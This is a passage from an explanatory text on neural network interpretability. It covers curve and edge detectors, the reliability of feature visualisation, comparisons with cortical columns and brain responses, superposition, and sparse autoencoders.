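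The weights provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of images. An earlier layer contains simpler curve detectors, and a 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each of them to a detector in 3b. When the two have the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, so the later unit adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along the whole arc. When they have opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative. Later units that detect circles and spirals take input from the curve detectors, as one would expect. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used this reading of the weights to build an artificial network with weights set by hand. Olah and colleagues report that this network reproduced much of the original detectors' behaviour. This is a demanding test, because a wrong description would probably have produced a network that behaved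 differently.

The ten units leave gaps in the range of orientations, and other units that each respond to two different curves partly fill them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) revisited these gaps with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. It found more curve detectors among these directions, which are called latents. Some units that had seemed uninterpretable also contributed to interpretable latents. The original study was right about the curve detectors it found, but it missed others because it looked at one unit at a time.

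The line between shapes and objects is also less clear than the popular account suggests. A unit in the next layer, 4a, responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. It can look like a curve detector with some odd extra responses, but Cammarata and colleagues think it is better described as a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions. They admit that such descriptions can be subjective.

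### How far to trust feature visualisation

Another argument for the curve detectors came from feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to produce a picture that strongly activates a chosen unit. For the curve detectors, it always produced curves. Olah and colleagues held that this establishes a causal link, because everything in the picture is there to increase the activation. That holds for the synthetic picture, but a photograph may activate the same unit for a different reason.

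Experiments with human participants suggest that these pictures are only moderately informative. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), people saw examples of what activated part of a network and chose which of two new images would also activate it strongly. They were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic pictures and 92 per cent with photographs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann and Borowski gave participants the harder task of predicting which of two patches, when covered up, would change a unit's activation more. Synthetic pictures raised their accuracy only from 60 to 68 per cent, and simpler kinds of picture helped about as much.

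Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) that feature visualisation can be badly misleading. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that distinguished photographs from the synthetic images feature visualisation generates. A unit could then respond to feathers in photographs while its visualisation showed a doughnut. When they manipulated the whole final layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

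Ordinary networks have no such circuit, so the researchers also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. If a visualisation for the class "cat" shows what the network responds to in cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats do. Through the first two thirds of the network, visualisations produced activations no more similar to those from photographs of the same class than photographs of unrelated classes did. The test used only visualisations of final-layer units, which are the furthest from the input, so it provides little direct evidence about curve detectors a few layers in.

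Geirhos and colleagues also proved a general limit. Suppose that someone knows the images that give a unit its highest and lowest activations, f_max and f_min, and wants to predict its activation for every other image. Always guessing the halfway value gives an error of at most

(f_max − f_min)/2

No other rule can guarantee a smaller error, even for someone who knows that the unit belongs to a neural network. For every unit, there is a possible unit with the same two extreme images on which the rule would do at least as badly. This result covers the worst case, and the human participants' 82 per cent accuracy suggests that real units are usually more predictable. Still, Geirhos and colleagues recommend the method only for exploration, alongside other evidence. There is plenty of other evidence for the curve detectors, but for most units nobody has drawn test images or rebuilt the weights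 by hand.

More natural-looking pictures may not solve the problem. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) complain in *VITAL* that existing methods often produce unrecognisable images with repetitive patterns, and they propose a method whose results people find easier to understand. But *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out that a visualisation may need to look unnatural to be informative. If a unit responds to something people wouldn't expect, making its picture look more like a photograph could hide that.

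### Early layers of vision transformers

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and use the same weights to turn each patch into a vector. A series of blocks then combines information from different patches. After the first step, these models have no convolutional layers like AlexNet's, so they are a good test of whether edge and curve detectors depend on such layers.

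*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found many of the same detectors. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers and labelled about 6,600 latents by hand. Early latents mostly responded to colours, lines and other simple patterns, and later ones to objects and their parts. The second layer of one model had curve detectors whose angles together covered the full circle. One of the circuits they traced combined colour contrasts into lines, lines into curves, and simple curves into more complex ones, much as InceptionV1 does. This is the best support so far for Olah and colleagues' suggestion that different networks learn similar detectors. In 2020, they had found curve detectors in InceptionV1, AlexNet and two other networks, but called the evidence anecdotal.

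In the transformers, one early latent detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lines up with the grid of patches. Recognition does not always begin with edges. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the most important latents in layers 0 to 5 responded to the colour green. Round shapes became important only at layer 6, and a latent specific to Granny Smiths appeared at layer 9. The researchers estimated the connections between latents from gradients, so the circuits are approximations.

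*From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) seems at first to contradict the idea that edges come first. Sanghavi used probes, small classifiers trained to read a feature off a network's activations, to find which image patches contained a boundary that most human annotators had marked. He scored them by average precision, for which 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.34 on his test images. The score was 0.46 before the transformer's first block, rose to 0.82 after three blocks, peaked at 0.83 after five, and fell to 0.62 at the end. A transformer with random weights stayed at about 0.60 after the first few blocks, so the trained network had learned much of what the probes found.

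The low score at the start doesn't show that the first step lacks edge filters. Apart from position information, the vectors at that stage are linear functions of the pixels, and the probe is linear too. If a change from light to dark raises the probe's output above its value for plain grey, the reverse change must lower it by the same amount. The probe therefore can't detect both kinds of edge, whatever filters the network has. The human annotators also marked the outlines of objects, which take more context to identify than a local change in brightness.

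A high probe score can also be misleading. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) used probes to separate objects from their backgrounds. Probes on early layers did better than chance on natural images but fell to about chance on artificial images designed to test generalisation. These probes had apparently learned patterns that only happen to accompany objects in photographs. Probes on middle layers gave the best results.

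### Why edge detectors recur

The most influential explanation comes from a study with no labels and no backpropagation through layers. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, looked for a set of patterns φᵢ that could be added together to reproduce any small patch of a photograph:

I(x, y) ≈ Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

Here I is the brightness at each point, and aᵢ is the amount of pattern i in the patch. They adjusted the patterns to make two things small at once: the error in the reproduced patch, and a penalty on using many patterns together. Apart from a scaling constant, the total cost was

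E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

where the first sum runs over the pixels and λ sets the weight of the penalty. One choice of S was log(1 + a²). With this choice, using one pattern with a strength of 1 costs 0.69, while using two with a strength of 0.71 each costs 0.81, although the sum of squares is the same. The method therefore favours sparse descriptions, which use a few patterns strongly and leave the others near zero.

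Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest. The patterns started random, but nearly all became small groups of stripes, each with its own position, orientation and scale. They looked much like AlexNet's striped filters and the receptive fields of certain cells in the visual cortex.

The result depends on the photographs as well as the method. When Olshausen and Field made artificial images by adding together a few bright pixels, the method learned single pixels, and it learned gratings when they used a few wide gratings instead. Photographs contain many edges, and describing an edge takes many pixels or gratings but only a few edge-like patterns.

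Correlations between pairs of pixels are not enough to produce this result. Principal components analysis, a standard method that uses only those correlations, gave patterns that spread across the whole patch. It gave the same patterns for scrambled images that kept the pairwise correlations of photographs but not their edges. As Olshausen and Field (1996) explain in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, many important regularities in natural images involve more than two pixels. The theory of deep linear networks relies on pairwise correlations between inputs and outputs, so it is unlikely to explain edge detectors by itself.

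Sparse coding shows that edges are a compact way to describe photographs, but an image classifier's loss has no term for reproducing the image and usually none for sparse activations. One plausible reason classifiers learn edges anyway is that a first layer used to distinguish 1,000 categories has to preserve most of what is in the image, since almost any detail could matter for some category. Loose blobs are enough for the first layer of the digit network, which only has to distinguish ten digits that always appear in about the same place.

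*Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) reports that transformers trained on simulated prenatal visual input became sensitive to oriented edges in their early layers and to shapes in later ones. This suggests that edge detectors can develop from images much simpler than ImageNet photographs.

Small shared filters also help, because one filter can learn from every part of an image and then detect the same edge anywhere. AlexNet is built with them, and the first step of a vision transformer also applies shared filters, usually 16 by 16 pixels. Olshausen and Field likewise took their patches from all over the photographs. Most of the patterns they learned were smaller than the patch, while principal components filled it, so a small patch doesn't by itself produce localized edge patterns.

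Penalties on the weights probably matter less. Weight decay shrinks large weights most, while a penalty on the weights' absolute values pushes all of them equally hard and so sets many to exactly zero. *How Neural Networks See (Part 1)* (Guerzhoy and Zhang, 2018) compares the two in networks with 300 hidden units that identify actors from photographs. Either penalty can remove weights that contribute little, including those left over from the random initial values. But neither depends on which pixels are neighbours, so neither can favour edges unless the data already do.

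The digit network differs from AlexNet in its images, wiring, size and task, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most. No experiment described here varies these factors one at a time.

The influence of the task and its training images is easiest to see in deeper layers. ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many units for dog heads and other dog parts. ImageNet's photographs of freight cars often include graffiti, and the 2025 study of vision transformers found a graffiti latent that contributed to the classification "freight car". When the researchers suppressed such latents for seven classes, the network became better at distinguishing the objects from things that tend to appear with them. Its score on that test rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while its overall accuracy fell by only a tenth of a percentage point.

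## The comparison with cortical columns

AlexNet's striped filters resemble the receptive fields of cells in the visual cortex, and people sometimes go further and compare hidden units to cortical columns. A column is a group of cells defined partly by their location, so the comparison fits some parts of a network much better than others. Neuroscientists also disagree about whether columns have a function.

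### Columns in the brain

The cerebral cortex is a folded sheet of tissue about two millimetres thick, with cells arranged in six layers. In the 1950s, the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle lowered microelectrodes into the part of a cat's cortex that receives signals from the body. *The life of the cortical column* (Haueis, 2016) recounts that a liquid-filled chamber over the opening in the skull kept the brain from moving with each heartbeat, so Mountcastle could record from single cells for hours. Some cells responded when the researchers bent the cat's hairs, others when they pressed its skin or rotated a joint.

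When the electrode went straight down, the cells along its path usually responded to the same kind of stimulus on nearly the same patch of the body. When it went in at 45 degrees, the patch gradually shifted. Mountcastle concluded in 1957 that the cells form vertical columns, at most half a millimetre wide, that extend through the layers of the cortex. His co-workers found the idea so doubtful that they asked not to be named as authors.

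David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found something similar in vision. In 1958, after they had spent hours showing spots to an anaesthetised cat, the edge of a glass slide cast a thin moving shadow on its eye, and the cell they were recording fired rapidly. They went on to find that most cells in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, respond best to lines or edges at a particular angle. *Brain Mechanisms of Vision* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1979) reports that in monkeys, turning the line by 10 or 20 degrees greatly reduces or abolishes the response.

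A "simple" cell responds only if the line is in exactly the right place, as if the cell added up signals from a row of spot detectors. A "complex" cell still responds if the line shifts slightly, as if it received input from several simple cells with the same preferred orientation. Fukushima's S-cells and C-cells follow this scheme, although Hubel and Wiesel had no direct evidence for the wiring.

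An electrode that went straight down met cells with the same preferred orientation, except in part of layer IV, where the cells have none. On a slanted path, the preferred orientation changed by about 10 degrees every 25 to 50 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), so a full turn of 180 degrees takes 0.45 to 0.9 millimetres. To see the pattern directly, Hubel and Wiesel injected a monkey with a radioactive sugar that active cells absorb and showed it vertical stripes for 45 minutes. The active cells formed bands about 0.57 millimetres apart. There is also another set of bands, each about 0.4 millimetres wide, whose cells alternately favour the left eye and the right eye.

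Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, distinguish three structures that researchers have called columns:

| Term | Approximate width | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Minicolumn | 0.03 to 0.06 mm | A narrow vertical band of connected cells |
| Column | 0.2 to 0.7 mm | Cells with similar preferences, such as one orientation |
| Hypercolumn | 1 mm | Cells for every orientation and both eyes, covering one part of the visual field |

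The range for columns comes from *Origins of Functional Organization in the Visual Cortex* (2020) and applies to orientation columns in animals such as cats and primates. Because preferred orientation changes in such small steps, a column's width depends on how similar two cells must be to count as alike. Hubel and Wiesel conceded in 1974 that either the definition of a column had to be broadened or the orientation system was not strictly columnar. The edges of a hypercolumn are also arbitrary. Hubel and Wiesel compared the cortex to wallpaper, where a repeat of the pattern can start anywhere.

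### Matching the parts

The comparison works best for a convolutional network. A hidden unit corresponds to a single cell. The edge-detecting unit with weights of +4 and −4, for example, has an excitatory strip beside an inhibitory one, as many simple cells do. A filter corresponds to all the cells that share a preference but cover different parts of the visual field. When Hubel and Wiesel showed the monkey vertical stripes, the radioactive bands marked roughly the cells that would correspond to a single vertical filter.

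All the filters at one position correspond to a hypercolumn, which contains cells for every orientation in its part of the visual field. AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters similarly cover many orientations at each position. Cells one or two millimetres away in the cortex respond to an entirely different part of the visual field.

The numbers are very different, though. Hubel and Wiesel estimated that about 100,000 cells lie under each square millimetre of cortex, roughly a thousand times the number of units AlexNet has at each position. The macaque's primary visual cortex covers about 15 square centimetres, enough for about 1,500 hypercolumns, while AlexNet's first layer applies its filters at 3,025 overlapping positions.

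A hidden unit is therefore a poor match for a column of any size. The closest thing to an orientation column would be a few units at the same position whose filters have similar orientations, but nothing in the network groups them.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A cortical column is defined by the location of its neurons, but the units in an ordinary hidden layer have no locations relative to one another. Swapping two hidden units in the digit network, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, would leave every output the same. A convolutional layer keeps a map of the image, but the order of the filters at each position is usually just as arbitrary.

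The word "layer" is also misleading, because the six layers of the cortex lie within a single area and have different connections. In the primary visual cortex, most input arrives in layer IV. Layers II and III send signals to other cortical areas, layer V to the midbrain, and layer VI back to the relay station that supplies the input. In the digit network, units in the same hidden layer have no connections to one another and send signals only forwards.

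Shared filters have no known counterpart in the brain, because each cell in the cortex has its own connections. The cortex also treats positions unequally, representing the centre of the retina about 35 times as finely as the far periphery.

Cortical columns and the digit network differ most in the role of learning. Hubel and Wiesel found orientation-selective cells in newborn monkeys and concluded that most of the wiring was innate, whereas the digit network starts with random weights. Experience still affects the cells, however. Haueis recounts that in kittens given an artificial squint, almost every cell in a later recording responded mainly to one eye.

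Backpropagation would be hard for the brain to carry out, because a cell's error signal depends on the strengths, or weights, of its outgoing connections, and no known mechanism sends those weights back to the cell. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, showed that exact copies of the weights may be unnecessary. When they sent errors backwards through fixed random weights, the forward weights gradually adjusted until the errors became useful. But Bartunov and colleagues (2018) found that this method and several related ones did much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet.

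Other researchers look for the error signal in the cells' activity. *Backpropagation and the brain* (Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues, 2020) suggests that feedback connections change cells' activity and that these changes guide learning. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song and colleagues, 2024) argues instead that activity first settles into the pattern that learning should produce, and the connections then change to match. These proposals show how a brain might learn through many stages, but none has established that the visual cortex learns that way.

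### Whether columns have a function

In *The cortical column: a structure without a function*, Horton and Adams (2005) reviewed fifty years of research and reached "the disappointing realization that the column may have no function".

Haueis and Margulies describe three problems that have persisted despite better methods. The first is that columns lack clear boundaries. Mountcastle found none under the microscope, and later proposed that minicolumns are separate units because their vertical connections are stronger than their horizontal ones. But in the cat's visual cortex, about 90 per cent of the connections reach cells more than a tenth of a millimetre outside the minicolumn.

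Another problem is that many areas are not organised in columns. In the primary auditory cortex, for instance, maps of particular sound features are often confined to certain layers.

The third, variation between animals, is the strongest evidence against a function. About 30 per cent of the squirrel monkeys examined had no eye-preference columns. Others had them in only part of the primary visual cortex, although their vision was intact. It is hard to argue that sight depends on a structure if animals of the same species can see normally with or without it.

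*Columnar connectome* (2019) defends the older view that columns are modular processing units. It points out that one stimulus can strongly activate the tens of thousands of cells in a column, producing a coherent response that several recording methods can detect. This is good evidence that the grouping exists, which Haueis and Margulies also accept, but it doesn't show that the grouping helps the cells process anything.

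Columns may simply be a convenient way to pack cells into a sheet. Hubel and Wiesel noted that the visual cortex has to handle at least four variables: two for position, one for orientation and one for eye preference. The sheet has only two dimensions, but dividing it finely makes room for cells for every orientation and both eyes at each part of the visual field. Placing similar cells together would also shorten the connections between them.

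Orientation selectivity doesn't require orientation columns in rodents. Rats and squirrels have sharply selective cells, but cells with different preferences are mixed together in a "salt-and-pepper" arrangement. The mixture is not completely random, since Ringach, Mineault and colleagues (2016), in *Spatial clustering of tuning in mouse primary visual cortex*, found that nearby cells had slightly more similar preferences than distant ones, including across different depths. *A column-like organization for ocular dominance in mouse visual cortex* (2025) reports groups of cells with the same eye preference, but no orientation map in the part of the cortex studied. According to the same paper, others have found orientation minicolumns in several rodent species.

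A cell in a rodent's cortex can therefore prefer vertical edges while many of its neighbours prefer something else. But in the mouse, the cells with the most similar receptive fields still have the strongest connections with one another, as *How synaptic strength, short-term plasticity, and input synchrony contribute to neuronal spike output* (2023) notes. This resembles an artificial network, where the weights determine which units work together and the order of the units in a layer doesn't matter.

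Some neuroscientists still look for a basic circuit that repeats across the cortex. Their main candidate, the "canonical microcircuit", is a standard pattern of connections between cell types, with no fixed width or boundary. Researchers don't yet know whether all mammals share it.

The engineer and neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins gives columns a much larger role. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he estimates that the human neocortex contains about 150,000 columns and proposes that each one learns complete models of objects. A column combines what it senses with a location relative to the object, which it updates as the eye or finger moves. Many columns model the same cup at once and settle on a single answer by a kind of vote, carried over long-range connections. Hawkins's theory accounts for movement, which a classifier trained on still photographs does not, and researchers have begun to build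 software based on the theory. The lack of visible boundaries between columns is only a minor problem for it. A more serious one is that the theory requires much the same circuit to do much the same job throughout the neocortex, which is uncertain given the differences between areas and species. If Hawkins is right, the counterpart of a column would be an entire learning system, far more than a hidden unit.

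### Grouping in artificial networks

Units can form groups if something in a network's design makes their position matter. AlexNet is an accidental example. Krizhevsky and colleagues split it between two graphics processors because one didn't have enough memory, and put 48 of the 96 first-layer filters on each. The two halves exchanged information only at certain layers. After training, the filters on one processor mostly ignored colour, while those on the other mostly responded to it. The same division appeared in every training run, although which processor got which group varied.

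Voss and colleagues (2021) studied such divisions in *Branch Specialization*. InceptionV1 splits many of its layers into parallel branches, and related detectors often ended up in the same branch. Most of the curve detectors in layer 3b, for example, are in a branch with 5 by 5 filters. The researchers suggested that specialisation reinforces itself. Once the early part of a branch has a few colour detectors, the later part can make better use of colour, which favours more colour detectors in the early part. Filter size may account for some of the grouping in InceptionV1, because larger filters suit curves better, but it can't explain the grouping in AlexNet, whose two halves had filters of the same size.

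Branches create groups without creating a map. For a map, researchers have to give the units positions and make those positions affect training. Margalit and colleagues (2024) did this in *A unifying framework for functional organization in early and higher ventral visual cortex*. They assigned each unit a fixed place on a simulated sheet of cortex and trained the network to minimise

total loss = task loss + α × spatial loss

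where the spatial loss is low if units that are close together respond similarly, and α sets how much this matters. An early layer developed a smooth map of orientations much like those in monkeys. A later layer developed patches that preferred faces, bodies or places, as the human visual cortex does. The match was best for an intermediate α, and for a task that didn't use category labels: recognising two altered versions of a photograph as the same picture.

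The spatial loss directly rewards grouping, so groups are expected. The same rule producing realistic maps at both an early and a late stage is more informative, because it suggests that one explanation may cover both stages in the brain. The simulated sheets have no depth, so they reproduce the map seen from above the cortex but not the vertical arrangement that gave columns their name.

In *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation and human visual behaviour*, Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025) dropped shared filters, giving every unit its own weights, and penalised differences between neighbouring units' weights. The network still developed orientation maps and clusters of units that preferred similar objects. People recognise objects more accurately in some positions than in others, and the network matched this pattern more closely than a convolutional network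 did. Deb and colleagues (2025) reported in *TopoNets* that a similar approach works in transformers, including language models, with little loss of performance.

### Predicting responses in the visual cortex

Another way to compare networks with the brain ignores layout altogether. Researchers show the same images to an animal and a network, and then try to predict each cell's response from one layer's activations:

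predicted response = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + cₙaₙ

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations, and the researchers choose the coefficients c₁ to cₙ to fit the cell's responses to some of the images. The score depends on how well the formula predicts the cell's responses to the rest, usually after a correction for random variation in those responses.

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) used this method in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. The last layer of a network trained to recognise objects accounted for about half of the predictable variation in neural responses in the monkey inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of vision. An intermediate layer predicted responses in an intermediate visual area better than the last layer did. Cadena and colleagues (2019) found that a trained network also predicted the responses of cells in the primary visual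 cortex better than a standard bank of Gabor filters did, which suggests that edge filters alone don't fully describe even the kind of cells Hubel and Wiesel studied.

For a time, better classifiers were also better models of the brain. *Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018), which combined several tests of how closely networks resemble the brain, found that this held only up to about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. Linsley and colleagues (2023) reported that some of the most accurate networks had become worse at predicting activity in the inferior temporal cortex. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf) compared more than 600 networks and found that larger models and more training data kept making the networks' behaviour more like that of humans and other primates, but the accuracy of their predictions of brain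 activity levelled off.

These scores are weak evidence that the parts of a network match the parts of a brain. The formula can combine hundreds of units to predict a cell's responses even when no single unit resembles the cell. Conwell and colleagues (2024) found that networks with very different designs, including convolutional networks and transformers, predicted human visual cortex about equally well, so a network's high score doesn't show that the brain shares its design. Bowers and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, add that a network can predict responses using properties that accompany the ones the brain relies on. If round objects in the test images also tend to have smooth textures, a texture detector can predict the activity of a cell that responds to roundness. Bowers and colleagues recommend experiments that vary such properties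 separately, as Cammarata and colleagues did with their drawn curves.

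## Neurons, directions and superposition as carriers of features

A pattern across many hidden units, instead of a single unit, may carry a learned feature. Such a pattern may also be the best predictor of a brain cell's response.

### Units with several meanings

The simplest arrangement would be one unit per feature. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 come close to this, but a later layer of the same network has a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. It doesn't seem to respond to anything that cats and cars have in common. According to Olah and colleagues, its feature visualisation shows whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

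Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add a causal condition. The unit must respond strongly to two distinct concepts, and changing its activation must also affect the network's behaviour in connection with both. Polysemantic units make a network's weights hard to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them covers 25 possible connections between meanings.

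The cat-and-car unit detects both cat faces and car fronts, so its activation alone doesn't indicate to the next layer which one is in the photograph.

### Features as directions

A combination of units can separate what one unit mixes up. If a second unit responds to car fronts but not to cats, subtracting its activation from the first unit's leaves a signal for cats alone. The linear representation hypothesis generalises this idea. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a representation is linear if features correspond to directions in activation space. When several features are present, the layer's activation vector is

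x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃ + …

where dᵢ is the direction for feature i, and xᵢ is the strength with which that feature is present. For gradable properties such as redness, xᵢ can track the degree, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes.

The linear representation hypothesis has a weak form, in which networks represent some features as directions, and a strong form, in which this is true of all the features they use. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) credit this distinction to the interpretability researcher Lewis Smith in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) defines the strong form more loosely, as "all or the vast majority" of features, so a few counterexamples would not refute it.

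The best-known evidence for the weak form comes from networks that turn words into vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if one direction encoded gender. The method is less reliable than this example suggests. Lee and colleagues report that one set of word vectors gave the right answer for 75 per cent of such analogies in one test and under 30 per cent in a larger one.

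In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes could tell from the activations whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent 99 per cent of the time. Earlier linear probes, trained to tell black discs from white ones, were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, which had looked like evidence against linear representation. The network had a clean linear detector for "mine" but not for "black". Whether researchers find a detector can therefore depend on how they describe the feature.

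Researchers may fail to find a direction only because they chose the wrong description, and finding one for one feature doesn't show that another feature has one. In two language models, for example, researchers found a direction for the relation between a country and its capital but none for the relation between a company and its chief executive, which came up less often in the training text. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is testable only if it specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the data.

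### Three features in two dimensions

A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can store more than two features if their directions overlap. This is superposition. Take three features and give them directions of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The overlap between two directions is their dot product, which is calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. For any two of these directions, it is −0.5.

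Suppose the two units are linear and feed three ReLU units, one for each feature, with weights d₁, d₂ and d₃. If only feature 1 is present, with a strength of 1, the activation vector is (1, 0). The weighted sums at the three ReLU units are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU turns the negative sums into 0, so the outputs are 1, 0 and 0, which match the strengths of the three features. Without the ReLU, the two absent features would each produce a false signal of −0.5.

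Errors appear when features occur together. With features 1 and 2 both present at a strength of 1, the outputs are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the later units pick out the right features at half their strength. If feature 1 stays at 1 but feature 2 has a strength of only 0.4, feature 2's total is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and its output is 0. If all three features are present at full strength, their directions cancel out and all three outputs are 0.

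Superposition is worthwhile only if features rarely occur together. If each of three features is independently present in 1 per cent of inputs, two or more occur together in about 0.03 per cent of inputs. That rises to 50 per cent if each feature is present in half of the inputs. Sparse features, meaning those absent from most inputs, are therefore central to explanations of superposition.

Five directions in the same plane would be 72 degrees apart, and neighbours would overlap by +0.31. A threshold at zero wouldn't remove this overlap, so each later unit would need a bias of about −0.31, which would reduce a correct signal from 1 to 0.69. In a layer of 512 units, by contrast, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.04, so the layer can hold far more than 512 directions with little interference between any two.

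Superposition also explains polysemantic units. In the three-feature example, the first unit's activation changes with all three features and the second unit's with two of them, even though each feature has its own direction. A direction in the network can therefore be a detector for F even when no single unit is.

But polysemantic units can arise without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a single unit that is either on or off and must help to predict which of four equally common symbols comes next. One of four features is present at a time, and each determines a different symbol. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct symbol. If the unit responds to one feature, that feature's symbol is certain when the unit is on, and the other three symbols each get a probability of ⅓ when it is off.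 The average loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the unit responds to two features, there are always two possible symbols, each with a probability of ½, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training would therefore favour the unit that responds to two features, even though no directions overlap.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features lie along unknown, overlapping directions, somebody has to find the directions. Sparse autoencoders, which turned up extra curve detectors in InceptionV1, are one way to do this. For an activation vector x, a sparse autoencoder computes how active each of its latents is, and then adds up the latents' directions to rebuild x:

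zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here zᵢ is the activation of latent i, eᵢ holds the weights that compute it, dᵢ is its direction, b and cᵢ are biases, and m is usually much larger than the number of units in the layer. Gradient descent adjusts all of these weights and biases to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

As in Olshausen and Field's sparse coding of photographs, the first part measures the reconstruction error and the second keeps most activations at zero. The directions have a fixed length of 1, since otherwise the procedure could reduce the penalty just by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

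Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to a very small language model, a transformer with one block and 512 ReLU units. One of its units responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained autoencoders on eight billion activation vectors and studied one with 4,096 latents in detail.

One latent responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens (words or pieces of words) were Arabic, but they made up 81 per cent of the tokens that activated the latent, and 98 per cent of those that activated it strongly. No single unit did anything similar, and the unit whose activation correlated most closely with the latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, which is important evidence because the autoencoder was trained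 only on the activations, not on their effects on the model's output.

The latent missed many Arabic tokens. In a random sample, it did not activate on the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic latent was active. The number of latents for a given kind of text also depended on the size of the autoencoder. An autoencoder with 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. The one with 4,096 latents had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. Because of it, there may be no answer to how many detectors a network has unless we specify how finely to divide the features.

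When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79 per cent of the improvement in loss that the layer provides. With an autoencoder of 131,072 latents, the model kept 94.5 per cent.

Larger autoencoders didn't find all the features of larger models. In 2024, one with 13 million latents had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Anthropic's language model Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah suggests that most features may be too rare for the method ever to find, and compares them to dark matter. His suggestion assumes that the model has a direction for each coffee shop, which the strong hypothesis predicts but critics dispute.

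### Tests against random baselines

An interpretable latent may reflect the text more than the model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers. A separate language model wrote a description of each latent and used it to judge which tokens activated the latent. In the larger models, its scores on this task were often similar for trained and random weights. The scores fell almost to chance when every occurrence of a token got a new random vector.

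A random transformer can produce good scores because it still passes on information about its input. Each word starts with its own vector, and random weights transform that vector in a consistent way, so an autoencoder can find a latent for the word "nature" even if the network has learned nothing about nature. Bricken and colleagues had also tested a model with shuffled weights and found many latents for single words, but they couldn't make sense of the others.

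Heap and colleagues found a similar difference. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while latents in random models usually stayed tied to one or a few. The scores did not reflect this difference because a latent for one word is very easy to describe. A high score is therefore evidence that a network has a detector for F, but not that training produced it. To show that training produced the detector, researchers need to run the same test on a random network and choose a feature more abstract than a single word.

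*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders find the right directions when researchers already know those directions. The team generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and added about 20 of them together at a time to create artificial activations. In the more realistic version of the test, some directions occurred far more often than others. Four recent types of autoencoder each accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

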